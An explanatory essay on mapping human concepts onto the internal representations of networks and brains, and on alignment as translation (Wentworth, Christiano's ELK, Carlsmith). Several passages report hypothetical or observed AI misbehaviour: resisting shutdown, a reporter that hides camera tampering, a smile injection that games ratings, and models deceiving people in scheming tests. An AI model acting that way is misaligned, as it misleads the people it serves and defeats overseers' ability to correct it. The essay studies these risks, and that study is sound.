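# Mapping human concepts onto the internal representations of machines and brains

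## What does it mean to map a concept onto an internal representation?

A concept is a category, such as "tree" or "promise", or a property, such as "fair", that people use to recognise things and reason about them. The numbers inside an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's language and image systems, aren't labelled with concepts, and neither is the firing of cells in a brain. Mapping a concept onto an internal representation means identifying which pattern in the numbers, or in the firing, corresponds to the concept, and giving evidence for the match. Neuroscientists have developed methods for this over more than a hundred years, according to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), and researchers who study artificial networks now borrow many of them.

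### From an input to a point in a space

A photograph enters a network as a list of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A whole layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b the constants, f the nonlinear function and h the list of activations passed to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs of the last layer fit the examples, and nobody decides what the units in the middle layers will respond to.

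The list h is the layer's representation of the input. If the layer has 1,000 units, h is a point in a space with 1,000 axes, one for each unit, called the layer's representation space. To study a layer, researchers feed it a fixed set of inputs and stack the resulting lists into a matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a representation as this matrix.

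*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a brain region in the same way, with each neuron as an axis and the firing pattern evoked by a seen object as a point. Nobody can record every neuron, so the measured space has fewer axes. Electrodes record a sample of cells, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* therefore uses the term "response channels", which may be neurons, recording sites or voxels. Brains are also noisy, so the same picture evokes a somewhat different pattern each time, whereas a network with fixed weights normally produces the same activations.

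### What a human concept might be

What counts as a human concept is less settled than what counts as a machine's internal representation. The oldest account identifies a concept with a definition. BACHELOR (philosophers write concepts in capitals) breaks down into UNMARRIED and MAN, and applies to everything that meets both conditions and nothing else. *Concepts* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that one list of conditions then accounts for how people learn the concept, how they apply it and what it refers to. But very few definitions have survived scrutiny. Philosophers took KNOWLEDGE to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in 1963, and they still disagree about what should replace it. Psychologists also found that people rate apples as more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit. A definition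 doesn't explain these differences, because apples and plums meet any definition of fruit equally well.

Prototype theory, which Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s gave an experimental basis in psychology, starts from typicality effects. Something counts as a fruit if it has enough of the properties typical of fruit, and no single property is essential. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) puts this mathematically. Each item is described by its values on n properties, the distance between two items is a weighted sum of their differences, and an item is assigned to the category with the nearest prototype, which is roughly the average of past instances. Distance from the prototype then predicts slow and unreliable judgments about odd members. More considered judgments do not follow resemblance so closely. Most people, including children,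 hold that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Prototypes also combine badly. The typical pet fish is brightly coloured, but the prototypes of a pet and of a fish give no reason to expect that.

In the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory, a concept is a region in a space whose axes are qualities (Scholz, 2025, *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*). In the standard example, colour, the axes are hue, saturation and brightness. Each point is a possible shade, the distance between two points reflects how different the shades look, and GREEN is a region. Researchers build such a space by asking people how alike pairs of colour patches are, then placing the patches so that the distances fit the answers as well as possible. Gärdenfors holds that natural concepts occupy convex regions, which means that any shade between two greens is also green. The theory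 also accommodates prototypes, because assigning every point to its nearest prototype divides the space into convex regions.

Anyone who searches a network for a concept relies on one of these accounts. The definitional account suggests looking for separate signs of each condition, the prototype account for a centre with graded membership around it, and Gärdenfors's account for a region that contains every point between any two of its points. Otsuka notes that similarity accounts suit networks well, because networks already turn words and images into points and training often draws similar items together. This is a point about the mathematics, and Otsuka stays agnostic about whether human brains work the same way. Some philosophers think that one concept has several structures at once, with typicality used for quick sorting and something closer to a theory used for reflection. If they are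 right, a region that matches people's quick judgments about dogs could still be wrong for the altered dog.

### Readable, used, shared

A researcher who reports that a network "has" the concept DOG may mean that an observer can tell from a layer's activations whether the input showed a dog. The researcher may instead mean that the network relies on this information to produce its output, or that the network and its users have the same concept and classify the same things as dogs. People often mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of another.

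Readability is an easy standard to meet. In the weakest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. A person's heart rate represents excitement in this sense. A neural network layer with random weights also represents dogs, as long as the weights preserve the relevant differences between pictures.

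A network can carry information about a concept without using it. For example, a network trained to separate indoor from outdoor photographs may clearly encode whether a dog is present, because dogs change the picture, even if this information doesn't affect its output. Harding proposed criteria in 2023 to distinguish carrying information from using it, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. Under these criteria, the activations must carry information about a property, and the system must use that information for its task. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the second condition implies that removing the information from the activations should reduce performance on the task.

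Harding also requires that a representation be capable of error. For example, if a wolf can produce the "dog" pattern and the rest of the network then treats the wolf as a dog, the pattern represents dogs and has misrepresented the wolf. *Representation in large language models* rejects this requirement as a test, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing about a system's successes and failures. An experimenter who accepts Harding's condition must insert false information into the activations and check that the output follows it, which is harder than deleting information and checking that performance drops.

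Being able to read a concept from a system's internal representations, or showing that the system uses it, does not show that another system shares the concept. For example, two networks may both use a concept that an observer labels DOG, but one network's concept may also include wolves.

### Why the map is not given in advance

Units don't always stand for one concept each, so a researcher can't always label them one at a time. To see why, suppose a hidden layer has two units and no nonlinear function. The first unit measures how animal-like the input is, and the second measures how wild it is. The next layer uses weights W = (1, 2) to compute a single output, a caution score, which is the first unit plus twice the second.

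We can now rotate the layer by about 53 degrees, so that each list h becomes h′ = Rh, where R has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). We undo the rotation in the next layer by replacing W with W′ = WR⁻¹ = (−1, 2). The output is W′h′ = WR⁻¹Rh = Wh, the same as before for every input.

| Item | Original units (animal, wild) | Units after rotation | Caution score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (10, 0) | (6, 8) | 10 |
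| wolf | (10, 5) | (2, 11) | 20 |
| car | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but what each unit responds to has changed. The first unit used to respond equally to dog and wolf. It now gives 6 for the dog and 2 for the wolf, and an observer might well label it "tame animal". ANIMAL now lies along a slanted direction, 0.6 times the first unit plus 0.8 times the second, which still gives 10 for both animals and 0 for the car. This is why researchers look for directions as well as single units, using tools such as probes (small classifiers trained to read a concept from the activations) and sparse autoencoders (networks that learn a large dictionary of candidate directions).

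This freedom is more limited if the rotated layer ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to 0. If we add a bramble, which is wild but not an animal, at (0, 5), rotation takes it to (−4, 3), and the score is 10 in both networks. With a ReLU, the −4 would become 0 and the score would drop to 6. The axes of such a layer are therefore special, and only milder changes, such as swapping units, leave the scores unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* identifies six main groups of transformations under which researchers treat representations as equivalent, so anyone who compares two networks has to choose which differences to ignore.

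The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine made a related argument about language in 1960. A linguist with no dictionary hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and writes down "rabbit". The evidence fits "undetached rabbit part" equally well, since wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes an obvious test, in which the linguist points to the ear, then to the foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" favours the whole rabbit only if the linguist has translated "is the same as" correctly. If the native phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", the "yes" fits rabbit parts too.

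One change in the dictionary cancels another, just as R⁻¹ cancels R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes a general method that uses a proxy function. The function maps each object to a stand-in, and each predicate is replaced with one that is true of the stand-in exactly when the old predicate was true of the original. Every sentence keeps its truth value, but every term changes its reference. *Concept Alignment* (2024) applies this point to chatbots, arguing that taking part in a conversation does not by itself give a speaker the concepts that the other party intends. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) suggests that engineers who try to work out what a machine's categories refer to are like Quine's linguist.

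Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Quine thought the point about reference had a trivial proof, but he came to call his stronger thesis, that whole sentences have rival correct translations, a "conjecture". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to repair the "same as" test, and Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that some further compensating translation is always available. Quine accepted that translation works in practice, because linguists have good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit". But he let the linguist use only the speaker's behaviour as evidence, whereas an experimenter can inspect every weight in a neural network. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) argues that this can settle what a pattern stands for. In networks that classify handwritten digits, Lässig found that relations within the wiring can fix the content of a representation,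 and could decode the position of input units from the connections with an R² of up to 0.844, where 1 would be perfect. Digit classifiers are a narrow test, but the result suggests looking at relations, which stay the same when the labels change, as the most widely used method for comparing systems does.

### Comparing relations instead of units

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares how two systems represent the same items. Researchers show both systems the items and record the pattern of activity each item produces. For each system, they calculate the distance between every pair of patterns and put the distances in a table. They then correlate the two tables. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit stress, researchers don't need to know which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other, and the systems can have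 different numbers of units.

An imaginary brain region with three recording channels responds to the dog with (2, 4, 4), to the wolf with (4, 5, 6) and to the car with (6, 2, 0). For both this region and the network above, the full table of distances between responses is a square with zeros on the diagonal and every distance entered twice, so three distances are enough to fill it in.

| Pair | Network | Network after rotation | Brain region |
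|---|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| dog and car | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| wolf and car | 11.2 | 11.2 | 7 |

The network's distances correlate with the brain region's at 0.998, and their rank order is identical. A system that grouped things by whether they belong to a household, with distances of 10, 4 and 11, would have a rank correlation of only 0.5 with either. A match on three items is weak evidence, since shuffled labels would give a perfect rank match one time in six. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and researchers shuffle the labels many times to count how often the shuffled data correlate at least as well as the real data.

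The rotation doesn't change the table because it turns all the points together. The squared distance between Rh₁ and Rh₂ is (h₁ − h₂)ᵀRᵀR(h₁ − h₂), and RᵀR is the identity matrix for a rotation, so this equals the squared distance between h₁ and h₂. *NeuroLens* (2026), a study of recordings from the same brain over many days, cites this invariance as a reason to use RSA when the days have no common set of axes. But the invariance depends on the measure of distance. *NeuroLens* builds its tables from Pearson correlations, and one minus the correlation across units is a popular distance in the field. That measure discards the average across units, which a rotation can change. In the example, the rotation changes the correlation distance between dog and bramble from 2, the largest possible value, to 0.

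People's judgments can also supply a table, so the similarity ratings behind a Gärdenfors-style space can be compared in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe this comparison for the human inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. Both the brain patterns and people's judgments separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. The judgments also emphasized the distinctions between human and non-human and between natural and man-made.

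RSA can find two codes different even when the difference doesn't matter to the task. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, prove that a table of dot-product similarities stays the same only when a rotation or reflection links the two codes. Their simplest counterexample has four neurons that respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. If all four preferences shift by the same angle φ, a suitably adjusted linear readout still recovers the direction perfectly, but the similarity between the responses to two directions 90 degrees apart is sin φ cos φ, which ranges from 0 to one half as φ changes.

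The scores can also misrepresent how much two systems have in common. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared many small networks, each trained to report two features of its input. Networks trained on the same two features should have scored as most similar, followed by those with one in common. The scores departed substantially from this pattern because some features shape a network's representations more than others do, depending partly on their complexity. A high RSA score is therefore evidence that two systems arrange a set of items similarly. Finding out whether either system uses that arrangement requires an experiment that interferes with its activity.

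## Why describe AI alignment as a translation problem?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. People express their intentions through concepts, but a network's activations aren't labelled with concepts. Some researchers therefore see alignment as translation between two ontologies, where an ontology is the set of concepts or variables a mind or model uses to represent the world. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued for this view in his 2020 essay *Alignment as Translation*, and readers disputed it in the comments.

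### Cheap prediction and the missing "tree"

Wentworth notes that computing power and information both limit what software can do, and that both keep getting cheaper. He asks what would happen if both became free. Software would then have a model of the physical world accurate down to the molecules, and could use it to predict almost anything. This doesn't require a general-purpose AI, because special-purpose programs would approach the same limit.

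The remaining bottleneck would be telling the software what we want. A model that tracks every molecule need not contain anything that corresponds to "tree", because it can predict a forest from the molecules alone. Grouping them into trees would only discard detail. The model could also predict the vibrations in the air when someone says "cat", and the behaviour of every cell in a cat, without connecting the two. Someone or something has to translate between the structure of such a model and that of human concepts. Wentworth considers this the central problem of alignment.

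One reader objected that a real AI would probably model the world at many levels at once, as people do. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited data and computing power often will. But a machine's high-level concepts make translation easier only if they resemble ours, and he saw no reason to expect that except where the low-level structure of the world favours certain concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that it often does. This reply matters more for current systems than the limiting case of free data and computing power does, since language models learn from human writing and don't simulate molecules.

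### Five ways to translate

*Alignment as Translation* compares several ways of conveying human wishes to a machine with ways of translating English into Korean. One way is to translate by hand, as programmers do now. This is slow and error-prone because even a "high-level" language such as Python has no built-in concept of an oak tree. Better tools might help, but they would need a formal definition of "tree" in terms of low-level observations. Anyone who could write such definitions would probably be close to automating the translation.

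A third approach is to give the machine examples. This is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who don't realise they are supposed to be learning a language. The machine has to classify cases the examples don't cover, and it may not classify them as a person would. Wentworth accepts that some architectures would reliably draw the same boundaries as people, since different people divide the world into similar objects, but he doubts that more data alone would produce such an architecture.

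The fourth approach replaces instructions with rewards, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a high score. Somebody then has to check whether a translation deserves its reward. Wentworth mentions a possible method in which one group translates from English into Korean, another translates back, and both earn a reward if the result matches the original. But this check has the same weakness as Quine's dictionaries and the rotated network layer. If the first group always swaps the words for "cat" and "dog" and the second group swaps them back, every sentence returns to the original English even though the Korean sentences about cats are wrong.

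The last approach is to have the AI do the translating, which Wentworth expects to happen eventually. This would make the problem much smaller, because people would only have to convey one instruction, "please learn this language", and could then rely on examples. But they can't delegate that first instruction, because the AI won't try to translate anything until it has interpreted the instruction correctly.

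### Is trial and error enough?

Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for his *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the view but doubted that translation was the central problem. He thought it important that a dangerous AI would be optimising for something. If the main risk were mistranslation, he would look for an undo button and ways to make the system act slowly, like the shutdown systems in nuclear power plants. People could then stop a system that had misunderstood them. But an AI pursuing a goal might deliberately prevent anyone from pressing the button.

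Wentworth replied that optimisation is sufficient to make an AI dangerous but not necessary. A system that can make large, irreversible changes faster than anyone can intervene is dangerous even if it has no goals, just as a nuclear silo with a confusing control panel is. He also thought that slow, reversible systems would lose out commercially, since they would have to be slow enough for a person to check every step. Someone would also have to translate "reversible", which is itself a human concept.

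Shah estimated that slowness and reversibility would remove about 95% of the problems. Developers could start with tasks that are easy to check and relax their supervision as they gained confidence. They could then use the first system to help build a better-translated one that removed 99%, and so on. Wentworth disagreed mainly about the value of solving the remaining cases. He expected that solving 95% of the problems would bring less than 10% of the value, and perhaps less than 1%, partly because of industry experience with automation. A system worth so little might help build one that removed only 96%, and the next might remove only 96.5%, so the process might never reach the rare cases.

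He also saw a problem with ground truth, an independent source of correct answers. Someone with a dictionary that is 95% accurate can use it to ask a Korean friend for help, but may get the request slightly wrong. "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" and "What should I say if I want to convey this?" usually get similar answers, but not always, and the person can't use the dictionary to tell the two questions apart.

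Shah answered that people get ground truth by trying things and seeing whether the system did what they wanted. If everything goes wrong, they unplug it and start again. Wentworth objected that people will rarely see the failures they most need to see. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of staying hidden through 1,000 independent tests. Shah conceded that things might turn out this way. His intuition was that they wouldn't, but he said he had no good argument for that intuition. The exchange left open the empirical question of how often systems that pass ordinary tests go badly wrong in unusual cases.

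### What a person's values refer to

In *The Pointers Problem*, also from 2020, Wentworth asks what needs translating when an AI tries to serve a person's values. He models the person as an agent who chooses the action a that maximises E[u(X) | a], the expected value of a utility function u. The inputs X are mostly latent variables, quantities that the person uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly. For example, people care about trees and other people's happiness, and they infer both from the light that reaches their eyes. They care about the things themselves, so someone who wants her friends to be happy isn't satisfied if they only look happy to her.

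Suppose an AI shows a woman photographs of strangers and learns from how she rates them. She wants the strangers to be happy, but she sees only their photographs. She believes that half of all people are happy, and that happy people smile in 90% of photographs and unhappy people in 20%. By Bayes' rule, a smile makes her 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82% confident that a stranger is happy, and no smile makes her 11% confident. The AI can offer everyone a therapy that leaves 90% of them happy, or an injection that locks every face in a smile and leaves 10% happy.

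| Plan | People who are happy | Photographs with a smile | Her average estimate of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 90% | 83% | 70% |
| Injection | 10% | 100% | 82% |

An AI that maximises her ratings chooses the injection. It could instead describe the two plans and ask her to rank them, which would work here because she would recognise the injection for what it is. *The Pointers Problem* explains why this won't always work. People can't foresee all the effects of a complicated plan, and their models of the world may be wrong. The plan may also not fit into their model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model.

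Suppose the AI predicts the photographs from muscle tension, hormone levels and nerve activity, and has no variable for happiness. If it adopts the woman's model, it inherits her 82%, but if it keeps its own, more accurate model, her utility function has no input. The AI needs a function that takes the muscles, hormones and nerves and returns "happy" or "unhappy", and Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which function, if any, is the right one. Her behaviour can't fully settle this, because it shows only what she does with her estimates and nothing about how she values people her choices never affect.

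Some concepts may have no right function. A person may value the happiness of ghosts, but no arrangement of matter corresponds to a happy ghost. If he only lights incense now and then, it is plausible that he would simply revise his values once he learned the truth, and that an AI could predict the revision. But if all his reasons for being honest and diligent refer to the ghosts of his ancestors, he may not trust his own first reaction to the news, and an AI that acted on a prediction of that reaction might not be serving his values. Wentworth is more hopeful about the concept of a tree, because examining one tree gives information about others. Even a very different mind could notice that pattern and use it to make predictions.

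### Translating without a bilingual speaker

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a literal translation problem in 2020 to make the difficulty concrete. Developers train a language model on large amounts of English and Klingon, the language of an alien species. None of the texts are translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in each, so in some sense it has probably learned enough to translate between them. The developers' problem is how to train it to translate as well as it can.

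They can't use human ratings, because a person who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations is better. They could have two copies of the model argue in front of a human judge. But if the dispute is over whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success", the evidence consists of faint hints spread over thousands of passages, and the meaning of each passage depends on other disputed words. They could also have the model complete a sentence that begins "The researchers analysed the Klingon phrase and concluded that it means". At best, the completion would match what human researchers would conclude, which may leave out some of what the model has learned. Christiano expected the same situation wherever models acquire intuitions that no person shares, for example about whether a business plan will make money. His only solution, which he called a vague hope, involved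 training a second model to help people with Klingon.

Anyone training a translator must first decide what makes a translation correct. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) had already proposed a formal answer for a simpler case in *Translating Neuralese*. They studied pairs of networks that learn to cooperate in games by sending each other messages. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. Each message is a list of 64 numbers, in a code that the networks developed during training and the researchers call "neuralese". Nobody has paired neuralese with English, but people can play the same games as the networks. Andreas and colleagues treat two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

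If the speaker's situation is xₐ and the listener's is x_b, a message z leads the listener to the belief β(z, x_b) = p(xₐ | z, x_b), which is a probability for each situation the speaker might be in. The listener obtains it by Bayes' rule from how often speakers in each situation send z. The mismatch between z and a candidate translation z′ is

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ],

where the average runs over situations in which the messages are likely to occur. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over xₐ of p(xₐ | z, x_b) log[ p(xₐ | z, x_b) / p(xₐ | z′, x_b) ]. It is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they diverge. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest q. A conventional translation system would choose the phrase that people most often use in the same situations, even if that phrase carries little information.

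Andreas and colleagues give an example in which preserving beliefs and producing the right action require different translations. One language has a separate word for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. By the belief criterion, "many" is the better translation of "hexagon", since it leaves the listener considering the hexagon and the other many-sided shape equally likely, a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. "Few" rules out the hexagon, so its divergence is infinite, but it is the only word that guarantees the right lever, because the few-sided shape is also large. The researchers chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as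 cooperate with them.

They also proved that this choice limits how much expected reward the listener can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and q is at most D, then a listener who receives translations and acts rationally on them loses at most √(2D) in expected reward, compared with a listener who shares the speaker's language. This guarantee is useful only for close translations. For "hexagon" and "many", the bound is √(2 × 0.69), or about 1.18, but the loss can never exceed 1 anyway. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if D is 0.005 or less.

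In the driving game, translation by belief produced an average reward of 1.54, compared with 1.49 for the conventional method, 1.35 for random translations and 1.93 for networks that shared a language. In a separate test, a simulated human listener read a translated message and guessed which of two situations the speaker had been in. It guessed correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method did better in simpler games about colours and birds. Researchers can use the method in these games only because both players choose from the same set of possible situations, which the researchers can list and sample. Nobody has such a list in Christiano's case or in the pointers problem.

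### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a machine to report what it knows when its model of the world differs from ours. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

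In this thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The AI could predict that picture only if its model reflected the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore train an additional part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

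Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and the people each use a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The human diagram has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The AI's diagram has a variable for what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", goes through the points, finds the diamond and chooses the matching human value. Another, the "human simulator", takes only the video and the plan from the AI and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

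| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | safe | safe |
| Diamond visibly stolen | stolen | stolen |
| Diamond stolen, tampering that people can't detect | stolen | safe |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and have the same training error. If people mislabel even a few hidden thefts as "safe", the simulator has the lower error, because it reproduces their mistakes. The real network would be messier than a Bayes net, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough to rule this one out.

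The Alignment Research Center then ran a contest for solutions. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could earn that reward by responding to any hidden difference between the worlds, even one unrelated to the diamond.

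*Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) argues that learning from human writing doesn't remove the ambiguity. Training a model to predict what people write encourages it to learn how people decide that something is a tree, including that a convincing papier-mâché tree fools them. It gives the model much less incentive to learn what is actually a tree. Asking the model in plain English for what is "actually" a tree doesn't help, because it still has to interpret that word. The essay offers more hope for cases where the real category also helps the model make other predictions, because the model may then already have the concept and need only connect it to the word.

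### Could people learn the machine's concepts?

A direct translator has to fit everything the machine knows into variables that people already have. A later proposal treats alignment as two-way translation, because it expects AI systems to soon perceive much more about the world than people do. A person and an AI managing a fishery together, for example, would exchange information until they found a model that each could accept as a generalisation of its own. They would then look for a plan that both original models judged beneficial, act on it, and repeat the process as they made new observations. People would do most of the learning. For interpretability research, this favours working out a network's own concepts over searching it for human ones.

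In Wentworth's version, the machine must learn what people mean before it can help them. Two-way translation also lets people discover that their own categories were poor, as doctors might if a machine showed them that one disease was really several. But the proposal explicitly excludes bargaining power, trust and manipulation, which are the hard parts of the vault example. A person who learns a new concept from a machine depends on its explanation, and a human simulator would produce an explanation that merely sounds right to people.

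### If there is no faithful translation

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set out the contest's terms, assumes that the AI's model and the human model both reflect an underlying reality, and that some mapping between them exists. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers what would follow if no such mapping existed. He is trying to identify where he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, and his best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

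Wentworth imagines a powerful AI into which nobody can faithfully translate human concepts, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. The AI couldn't share human values, and it couldn't reliably follow instructions because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If it cared about keeping "humans" around, it would apply its own concept of them, and might replace us with something that satisfied that concept and took fewer resources. Researchers who inspected its workings would find only loose correlations with human concepts. Corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, might be an exception if even a very alien mind would have that concept. In such a world, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky's view of concepts a 10–20% chance of being basically right. If most human concepts do translate, and the translations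 aren't too long, he thinks the technical approaches become possible again.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was less absolute than Wentworth's scenario. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected larger differences in concepts to do with action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the workings of the mind that uses them, such as "easy to understand". A machine with no experience of effort might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky put human values and corrigibility in this last group. This partly answers another objection, that an AI with wholly alien concepts couldn't read human textbooks and would have to rebuild science from nothing. An AI could learn all our physics and still misunderstand what we want if the concepts of physics translate but those of ethics don't.

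Yudkowsky suspected that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about training. Even if a short translation exists, he doubts that current training methods can reliably direct an AI towards whatever goal its builders choose. Wentworth replied that he doubts this too, and places his hopes in other methods. So they agree that a good translation wouldn't be enough.

### Understanding a concept without acting on it

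The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2014, in a passage that *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* (2022) quotes. In his example, programmers give an AI the goal "make us happy", and it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI may well understand that they meant something else, but its goal is whatever their code specifies, so it would use its knowledge of what they meant only to pursue that goal. The essay concludes that a system's goal is separate from its knowledge, and that better knowledge makes it better at finding loopholes in a crude goal. Wentworth's first instruction, "please learn this language", can therefore fail either because the machine misunderstands it or because the machine understands it but has no reason to comply.

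Language models have made the first failure look less likely for everyday concepts. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is Carlsmith's reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, he points out that language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and so have to grasp "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" early in training. He contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't have made our ancestors want to maximise their genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. He argues only that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the system's motives.

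His evidence is mostly about behaviour. Fairly simple training on human feedback has produced models that behave well in many situations unlike those in their training. When models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, it has mostly been for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or playing a role. But Carlsmith also finds some of the reasoning that models write out in tests of scheming strange enough to suggest an alien mind, and he thinks their motives may prove alien on closer inspection. Good behaviour in ordinary cases can't settle the question because, as Wentworth told Shah, a model that values honesty and one that values looking honest behave differently only where people can't check. Researchers who study mistaken goals look for such differences by changing the situation after training.

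Carlsmith's main reply is that the translation may not have to be exact. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could likewise be safe with somewhat alien concepts, if those concepts lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a small error could be disastrous in a system that pursued its own long-term aims as hard as it could, and he thinks developers should avoid building one. If machines are smarter than people and have strange motives, he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down opportunities for power.

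## What goes wrong when a machine's concepts differ from ours?

Carlsmith suggests that a machine could be safe even with somewhat alien concepts. If so, it matters how much harm a particular mismatch does. Several groups have studied this in small settings, where researchers know what a person wants and can check what the machine infers.

### Mistaking ignorance for a preference

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) argue that a machine has to share people's concepts before it can learn their values, because what people value depends on how they understand their situation. For example, a pedestrian might stand in a bike lane while she waits to cross a road. An observer who assumes she has noticed the lane may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

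Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way for programs to learn what people want by watching them, is prone to this mistake. The program looks for a reward function R, a score for each situation and action, that would explain the person's behaviour. It also has a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. When it sees a path ζ, it applies Bayes' rule:

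P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R).

Here P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with the goals in R would take this path, allowing for some random slips. The calculation assumes that the person planned with T, the full and correct picture of the task. Rane and colleagues assume instead that people save attention by planning with a construal, a simplified picture T̃ that leaves some details out. The observer then has two unknowns to infer together:

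P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

In Rane and colleagues' main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is sometimes in a closed courtyard, which she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant. The researchers simulated this on three grids, and a walker who didn't know about the unlocked buildings reached the bakery on only one grid.

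A simplified calculation shows what an observer should infer from one visit to the bakery and two to the restaurant. It assumes that Alice goes to the place she prefers 90% of the time if she thinks both are available, and always goes to the restaurant if she thinks the bakery isn't. The table gives the probability of her three choices under each hypothesis.

| Alice prefers | She knows about the unlocked buildings | She doesn't know |
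|---|---|---|
| the bakery | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| the restaurant | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows uses only the middle column and is 90% confident that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who starts with all four hypotheses equally likely adds up each row, gets 0.909 for the bakery and 0.181 for the restaurant, and is 83% confident that she prefers the bakery. All the useful evidence comes from the one grid where she could see a route to both. If the bakery had been closed off on all three grids, the second observer would also have favoured the restaurant, with 63% confidence.

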